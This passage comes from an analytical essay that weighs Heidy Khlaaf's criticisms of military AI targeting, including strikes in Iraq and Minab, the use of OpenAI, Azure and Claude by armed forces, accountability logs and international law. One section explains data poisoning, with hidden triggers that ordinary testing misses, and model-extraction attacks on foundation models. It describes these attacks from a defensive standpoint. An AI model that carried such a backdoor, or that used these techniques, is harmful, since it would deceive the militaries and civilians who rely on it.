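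An army could test its reviewers by adding known false targets to the queue and counting how many they reject. Even reviewers who caught every one would leave two problems. They see only the targets the software puts forward, and War on the Rocks (2026) describes how such systems can narrow a commander's options before he knows there was a choice. They would also approve every lawful target, however many there were, which Shereshevsky considers the more serious risk. The law doesn't oblige an army to attack lawful targets, and in the past armies often attacked fewer of them because they could not find them all.

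### Can anyone trace the decision?

Khlaaf makes two claims about responsibility that need different evidence. In December 2023 she told Brumfiel that AI systems are so large and hard to explain that it becomes "impossible to trace decisions to specific design points" that anyone could be held accountable for. If the software fails, the blame might lie with the analyst who accepted its recommendation, the programmers, or the officers who collected the training data.

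"Impossible" is too strong, because an investigator who wants to know whether a commander acted properly can ask who set the threshold, what that person knew about the error rate, and who approved the strike. An army can record those facts however opaque the model is, even though it may well be impossible to say why the model gave a man 83 points and not 60. Traceability in this sense means a record that leads from the output back to the data, the design and the operators.

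Khlaaf later made a claim about how militaries use this obscurity, telling Democracy Now! in August 2026 that AI systems are "often used to launder accountability" and that this is "kind of the purpose" of them. Commanders certainly have an incentive to use AI this way. Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know?* points out that a commander who trusts his own judgement and gets it wrong may look negligent, whereas one who followed the AI can say he used the most advanced tool available. This doesn't prove that militaries buy the software for that reason. Khlaaf was more careful on PBS, where she allowed that they might not be trying to evade accountability, and asked who would then be responsible when something went wrong.

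### The death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi

Her main example is an American strike in Iraq. On the night of 2 February 2024, US aircraft attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. One strike hit a parked car and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student who was standing a few metres away, according to his brother. That month the chief technology officer of US Central Command, Schuyler Moore, said publicly that Maven's algorithms had helped identify the targets.

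The military accepted in 2025 that it had killed a civilian, and a general sent the family a letter of condolence. When reporters asked about AI, a spokesperson first said there was "no indication" that anyone had used it in the targeting, then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was one of those Moore had described. Both statements appear in Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), a joint investigation with The Independent.

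The case supports Khlaaf's complaint about records. Two years after the strike, the military could not or would not say whether its software had played a part. It may still have a log that the spokesperson did not consult or could not discuss. Airwars, which has read hundreds of US civilian-harm assessments, says those assessments have not examined the technology used in choosing targets.

It is weaker evidence for her claim that opaque models prevent tracing. Answering the reporters required knowing whether a neural network had been involved, not explaining how it worked. There is also no sign that software mistook al-Rawi for a fighter. He may have been a bystander at a target that the software, or an analyst, had identified correctly. The United States admitted killing him without settling what role AI had played, although the family says it received no compensation and the letter did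 not mention holding anyone to account.

### The school in Minab

In the second, far larger case, a strike destroyed a girls' school in the southern town of Minab on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war on Iran. Khlaaf put the death toll at 160 on Democracy Now!, PBS's interviewer said more than 170, and *Kill Chain* gives 175 to 180, most of them girls aged seven to twelve. By March, preliminary investigations had found the United States responsible.

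Khlaaf told PBS that outsiders can't tell whether the strike on the school was deliberate, an intelligence failure, an AI error or some mixture of these, and that this uncertainty is itself the problem. In August she still called the cause unclear.

Artificial Bureaucracy offers a more definite explanation. It attributes the fatal mistake to an old database entry, which journalists traced within weeks. A US intelligence database still listed the building as military, although it had been a school for years and a wall separated it from the neighbouring Revolutionary Guard compound. Maven processed the list. The school was on Google Maps and in Iranian business directories, but nobody searched. The essay compares the mistake with NATO's 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which involved no AI. American analysts had relied on outdated maps and a military database that did not show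 that the embassy had moved. Each review of that target relied on the one before it, so several checks repeated the same error.

The essay argues more broadly that calling Minab an "AI problem" lets the people who made the decisions avoid responsibility. Somebody chose to cut the time for deliberation, and somebody left the building on the list. This is close to what Khlaaf means by laundering accountability. She also objects to describing AI as if it had intentions, because that lets companies and armies say that the machine decided. She and the essay differ on the software's share in the failure. She stresses its inaccuracy, while the essay says that Maven passed along a human error too fast for anyone to catch.

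### Her remedy, and what the law already says

Khlaaf wants militaries to log whether AI made a recommendation. She told PBS that this would be "quite a trivial engineering feature to implement", and she is surely right if the log only records yes or no. Airwars reports that the US agency that runs Maven already puts a standard notice on AI-generated intelligence products, though the agency announced this only after the strike that killed al-Rawi.

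Investigators would soon learn very little, however, from a yes or no on whether AI was used. If AI helps to sort the satellite images, translate the messages and rank the targets, the answer will be yes for nearly every strike. A useful log would also record the source data and its date, the version of the model, the score and threshold, what the reviewer opened, and how long the review took. For Minab, the date of the database entry would have mattered more than anything about the algorithm. Recording all this takes more work, especially across systems from several suppliers, but it is ordinary engineering. Getting a military to show the log to outsiders is probably harder.

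The standard legal reply to Khlaaf is that commanders remain responsible whatever the software did. Experts interviewed for *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare* (Goodfriend, 2024) likewise attributed the destruction in Gaza to "concerted human decisions". Khlaaf, who blames the designers and deployers, doesn't disagree, but she is concerned about whether anyone can prove who was responsible. A war crimes conviction generally depends on what the accused knew or intended, and an officer who honestly believed a wrong recommendation may have committed no crime. Evidence that he knew the error rate and checked little would strengthen the case against him. The state can be liable even if no individual is guilty.

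Under Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I, a state that develops or acquires a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" must also determine, before using it, whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Anadolu's April 2025 article, in which Khlaaf appears, wrongly attributes this rule to the Geneva Conventions of 1949.

Whether it covers software that only gives advice is debatable, because the protocol doesn't define those terms. Mimran told SIGNAL Media that the Gospel is not a weapon but should count as "a means of warfare". If Lavender is "simply a database", as the IDF says, it looks more like a filing system, which nobody would expect lawyers to review as a weapon. The better reading probably depends on what the software does, and a program that ranks people for attack influences whom an army kills far more than a filing system does.

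Article 36 does not bind Israel or the United States by treaty, because Israel never joined the protocol and the United States signed it but never ratified it. Lawyers disagree about whether the duty to review weapons also exists in customary law, which binds states regardless of what they have signed. The US Defense Department reviews new weapons under its own rules. The duty to verify targets, however, is widely accepted as customary law. *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* traces that duty mainly to Article 57 of the same protocol. Even where Article 36 applies, it would not give Khlaaf the independent check she wants, since each state reviews its own weapons and need not publish the result.

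## How does Khlaaf connect Gaza to commercial AI models?

Khlaaf thinks the danger posed by Lavender and the Gospel extends to commercial products such as ChatGPT and Claude, even though the two systems are the Israeli military's own software. She wrote *Mind the Gap* (2024) with Sarah Myers West, a colleague at AI Now, and Meredith Whittaker of Signal, the encrypted messaging service. They accept that neither Israeli system is a foundation model, but argue that the two set a precedent because an army acted on error-prone predictions drawn from personal data and many civilians died.

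Companies were already promoting similar uses of commercial models. Primer Technologies, a defence contractor, advertised software that would write targeting reports from publicly available material, which is often wrong or deliberately misleading. Another proposal was to use images from OpenAI's DALL-E to help Pentagon computers find targets.

### What policymakers missed

*Mind the Gap* criticizes US policy for focusing on whether AI might help people build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, or 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Khlaaf and colleagues object that almost no model then passed the first threshold and that smaller models could match larger ones. Armies could therefore use existing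 models for intelligence, surveillance, target acquisition and reconnaissance (ISTAR) without triggering a report.

President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the objection applies to any rule that treats computing power as a measure of danger. The worry about biological weapons may still be justified, and a government can regulate both.

The paper also questions whether keeping a model's weights secret helps. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine its behaviour. Outsiders who can only send a model questions can still use its answers to recover some of its training data or to train a copy. The paper concludes that such attacks make the debate over publishing weights "futile". That goes too far, because an adversary who recovers only part of a model, as in the cited study *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, has much less than one with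 the whole file.

### Personal data and poisoned data

Developers train foundation models on text scraped from the web or bought from data brokers, much of it about real people. Details that help a company target advertisements can also help an intelligence service find someone. Khlaaf and colleagues therefore see commercial models as a link between consumer data and target lists. They also say no method reliably removes personal data from a trained model. To show what is already possible, they cite a project that combined smart glasses, facial recognition and a language model to work out strangers' names and jobs.

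Gaza is an imperfect precedent for this part of the argument. Lavender reportedly scored people using surveillance data Israel had gathered itself, and the smart-glasses project fed its model web pages found by a face search. Cleaner training sets would not have prevented either. Both cases better support restricting the data that people may give a model to analyse.

The paper's argument about supply chains is stronger. Safety engineers expect traceability throughout development. Commercial developers of foundation models don't have the records this requires, which would have to cover a vast number of web pages and the work of everyone who labelled data or rated the model's answers.

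Without it, a military can't rule out data poisoning, in which somebody plants misleading examples on pages that a developer later scrapes, so the model learns a fault. The fault may appear only in response to a particular trigger, which makes it hard to find with ordinary testing. A hostile worker who rates a model's answers could do similar damage. In August 2026, Democracy Now!'s interviewer recalled that Khlaaf had also warned of Russian and Chinese propaganda meant to skew language models' outputs.

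The paper's evidence for poisoning comes mostly from research demonstrations, so this danger was fairly hypothetical in 2024, and the paper makes the same complaint about AI-designed weapons. But armies normally guard against sabotage before it happens. The US Navy's chief information officer had already advised against commercial models for operational use because of their "inherent security vulnerabilities".

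The paper recommends that governments:

- treat personal information in training data as a national security risk
- require traceability for all military AI
- extend restrictions on the sale of personal data to models trained on that data
- limit the use of brokers' data for intelligence, especially data that an agency would otherwise need a warrant to get
- assess whether militaries can build foundation models without commercial ones

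A purely military model would solve only part of the problem. Khlaaf and her co-authors warn that it would still make mistakes and could still leak its training data.

### What the Associated Press found

In February 2025 the Associated Press (AP) reported that the Israeli military was buying OpenAI's models through Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Its reporters had reviewed internal company data and interviewed current and former Israeli soldiers and technology workers, most of them anonymously. The military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI technology peaked in March 2024 at nearly 200 times its level before the Hamas attack, but without a starting figure we can't tell how heavy that use was. The data it kept on Microsoft's servers had doubled by July 2024, to more than 13.6 petabytes. The records didn't identify which OpenAI models the military used.

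An Israeli intelligence officer said the army used Azure, a commercial platform, to help prepare intelligence by transcribing and translating intercepted calls and messages. He searched the resulting text for terms and patterns, such as two people giving each other directions. By his account, analysts could then check what they found against the army's own targeting systems, which suggested the targets.

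Khlaaf told the AP that this was the first confirmation that commercial AI models were "directly being used in warfare". That seems fair if translating an enemy's phone calls counts as direct use, but it would mislead readers who took it to mean that GPT chose whom to bomb, which the AP did not report.

The investigation did find serious errors. One officer said a spreadsheet titled "finals" in Arabic was the only incriminating evidence in several people's files. It was an exam list naming at least 1,000 school students, whom the system had misidentified as potential militants. The officer caught the mistake. OpenAI has also acknowledged that Whisper, its transcription and translation model, can invent text, though the AP did not establish that the army used Whisper.

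The Israeli military declined to answer detailed questions about commercial products. It said that an Arabic-speaking officer must review any translated call used to identify a target, and that its AI tools produce more targets faster "but not at the expense of accuracy". OpenAI said it had no partnership with the Israeli military and that its policies forbid customers from using its products to develop weapons or harm people, but about a year earlier it had dropped a ban on military use and begun allowing some national security work. Google said it was committed to developing AI responsibly. Microsoft and Amazon declined to comment.

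### The "payment" mistranslation

Khlaaf's favourite example from the investigation is a mistranslated Arabic word. An officer told the Associated Press that the word can mean either "payment" or the grip on a rocket-propelled grenade's launch tube. In one case the software used the wrong meaning, and the person checking the translation did not notice at first. The officer, who was there by chance, caught the error. He said it could have put people who were talking about payments on target lists.

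When Khlaaf described this incident to Democracy Now! in August 2026, she said a large language model took "payment" to mean "payload" and "added people to a targeting list", and that someone caught the mistake. But the officer in the AP's report described a launcher grip, not a payload, and said only that people could have been added. The AP did not say what kind of software made the translation.

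Khlaaf's version leaves out that a person had already reviewed the translation and missed the error, which came to light only because a second person happened to be in the room. That detail helps her most, because it is better evidence against relying on human review than a story in which the safeguard worked.

In her April 2025 interview with Anadolu, excerpted in *Google, Amazon, & Microsoft allegedly complicit in war crimes* (Ozkan, 2025), Khlaaf had made a broader claim. She said the army used models like Google's Gemini and OpenAI's GPT-4 to translate and transcribe Palestinian communications, and that people then went onto target lists automatically, "purely based on keywords". The AP's officer did search for keywords, but he didn't describe any automatic step after that. The evidence about Gemini also seems weak. *The Destruction in Gaza* (Yildirim, 2025) cites a Washington Post report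 that the army had requested access to it, but a request doesn't establish what the army did with the model.

### Are the companies complicit?

In the same interview, Khlaaf told Ozkan that Amazon, Google and Microsoft were working with the IDF on intelligence and targeting even though they knew about AI's low accuracy and how the IDF meant to use it. She said the companies would be complicit if someone establishes that the IDF committed specific war crimes and if the companies "guided them in committing those war crimes".

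The second condition is hard to meet. The Associated Press found a three-year Microsoft contract worth $133 million and about 130 direct requests for support from the Israeli military in the first ten months of the war. In one urgent request, marked as coming from a Unit 8200 base, the military asked Microsoft to postpone maintenance because an outage could affect "life-saving systems". Microsoft clearly knew it was helping an army at war, but none of this shows that its staff guided an unlawful strike or knew of one in advance. A court might not require proof that staff guided a strike, since knowingly giving substantial help can be enough under some legal standards, but it would still have to establish what the company knew.

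The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reports in *Big Tech companies face allegations of war crimes complicity* that it asked six companies, including the three Khlaaf named, to respond to such allegations. Only Palantir, a data-analysis company that works with the Israeli military, responded.

Microsoft (2025) responded in May that an internal review and further inquiries by an outside firm had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to target or harm people in Gaza. But it also said it can't see what customers do with its software on their own servers, or what the Israeli defence ministry does in a government cloud run by other providers. The finding was much narrower than it sounded, because the review covered neither.

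Three months later the Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was using Azure to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls gathered through mass surveillance. Microsoft opened a second review. In September 2025 its president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the report and had cut off some cloud storage and AI services to a unit of the defence ministry. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith gave mass surveillance as the reason and made no finding about targeting. The reviewers examined Microsoft's own business records but none of the customer's data.

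Microsoft's withdrawal was partial. Hossam Nasr, a former Microsoft worker who campaigns against the company's Israeli contracts, told Yildirim that the "vast majority" of its contract with the Israeli military was intact. Intelligence sources said that Unit 8200 planned to move the data to Amazon's cloud, according to a Guardian report reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Microsoft closed its inquiry in June 2026 with the same findings and announced new human rights checks, but The Decoder notes that nobody had examined the contents of the military data.

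Microsoft's decision to enforce its terms against an important military customer is evidence that a supplier can still act after selling a general-purpose service, though it is not an admission of complicity. Microsoft acted only after journalists had found what its first review missed.

### Claude in the Iran war

In the 2026 war on Iran, a commercial model was reportedly used closer to the choice of targets. Khlaaf told Democracy Now! that the US Department of War had confirmed using Claude, Anthropic's language model, through Palantir's Maven to make targeting decisions. She did not say exactly what Claude did, which matters because "decision support" can mean summarising a report or ranking targets, and a mistake in the ranking is much more likely to kill someone.

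Anthropic had agreed to military work with two limits, which Open Magazine's *The Claude War* describes as no mass spying on Americans and no killing "without a human hand". The Pentagon demanded that the company allow every lawful use, then labelled it a supply chain risk.

The courts have disagreed about that label. In August 2026 a federal judge in California called it "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld it, with one judge dissenting (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The litigation concerns the Pentagon's treatment of a supplier and does not settle whether Claude is accurate enough to help choose targets.

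Anthropic considers its models too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, and Khlaaf infers that they must also be too unreliable for decision support. She argues that if officers approve nearly everything the software recommends, the two uses have nearly the same result.

The obvious objection to Khlaaf's inference is that human review makes a difference. Suppose a model recommends 100 targets and 10 are wrong. An autonomous weapon would attack all 10 wrong targets. If reviewers catch only one of them, nine are still attacked and Khlaaf's inference is nearly right, but it is badly wrong if they catch nine.

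So Anthropic can consistently oppose autonomous weapons and allow decision support, provided that the reviews of targets work. A company that takes this position has good reason to ask its military customers how long reviewers spend on each target, what other evidence they see, and how often they reject one.

### What companies mean by "safety"

Khlaaf thinks AI companies avoid such questions partly by changing what "safety" means. In an April 2025 paper, *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, she and Myers West argued that the companies' redefinition weakens the standards for military systems. Khlaaf told Democracy Now! that the companies are "reinventing safety" around whether models are autonomous, have intentions or are conscious, instead of whether they are reliable enough for their purpose.

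A company can truthfully say that a model passed its safety tests even if none of them measured how well it translates a Gazan phone call. A buyer who takes "safe" in the engineer's sense would be misled.

Her criticism of the other kind of research is less convincing. She says that AI "only does what we tell it to do", but in the same interview she concedes that developers may specify a task imprecisely. One of AI safety researchers' main worries is that a model will pursue a badly specified goal in a way nobody expected. They can study this without excusing the company or believing that the model is conscious.

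### Do models fail outside their training data?

Khlaaf's case against commercial models also relies on a general claim about the limits of deep neural networks, the technology behind foundation models. *Mind the Gap* says that these networks "cannot solve tasks outside of their data distribution and training data sets". In 2026 she still said that AI doesn't really understand anything beyond what it was trained on.

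Results in mathematics and computer science make the strong version of this claim hard to defend. In *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...* (October 2026), Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams refuted two long-standing assumptions about how fast computers can solve certain basic problems. One was that the time needed to find three numbers in a list that add up to zero must grow roughly with the square of the list's length. The paper lowers that exponent from 2 to 1.9992. According to a note by Vassilevska Williams on the write-up, an internal Anthropic model produced the proof, and she and Alman simplified and strengthened it. The model can't have copied the answer from its training data, because the problem was still open.

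Khlaaf could reply that a new proof still falls within the model's "distribution" because the model had trained on plenty of other mathematics. But if the term is broad enough to include the solution to a famous open problem, it is no longer much help in predicting where a model will fail.

However, these results don't show that a model would be reliable at targeting. Mathematicians can check a proof and discard it if it's wrong, so a failed attempt does little harm. An army usually has no definitive answer against which to check a suspected militant's membership, and it can't undo a strike.

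Khlaaf's argument would be stronger if she claimed only that a model's success on one task is poor evidence of its reliability on another, especially when conditions change. The American tests of image-recognition software and some evidence on Arabic support this narrower claim. Yildirim cites a Washington Post report that an internal Israeli audit found inaccuracies in some of the models the IDF used to translate Arabic. The Associated Press notes that transcription and translation models typically perform best in English.

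That evidence dates from 2025 or earlier, and newer models probably translate Arabic better. To find out whether they are good enough, testers could give them noisy recordings of Gazans talking about money, work and family, including words that can also refer to weapons. Arabic speakers from Gaza would check the translations, and the testers would count how often a model made an innocent conversation sound military.
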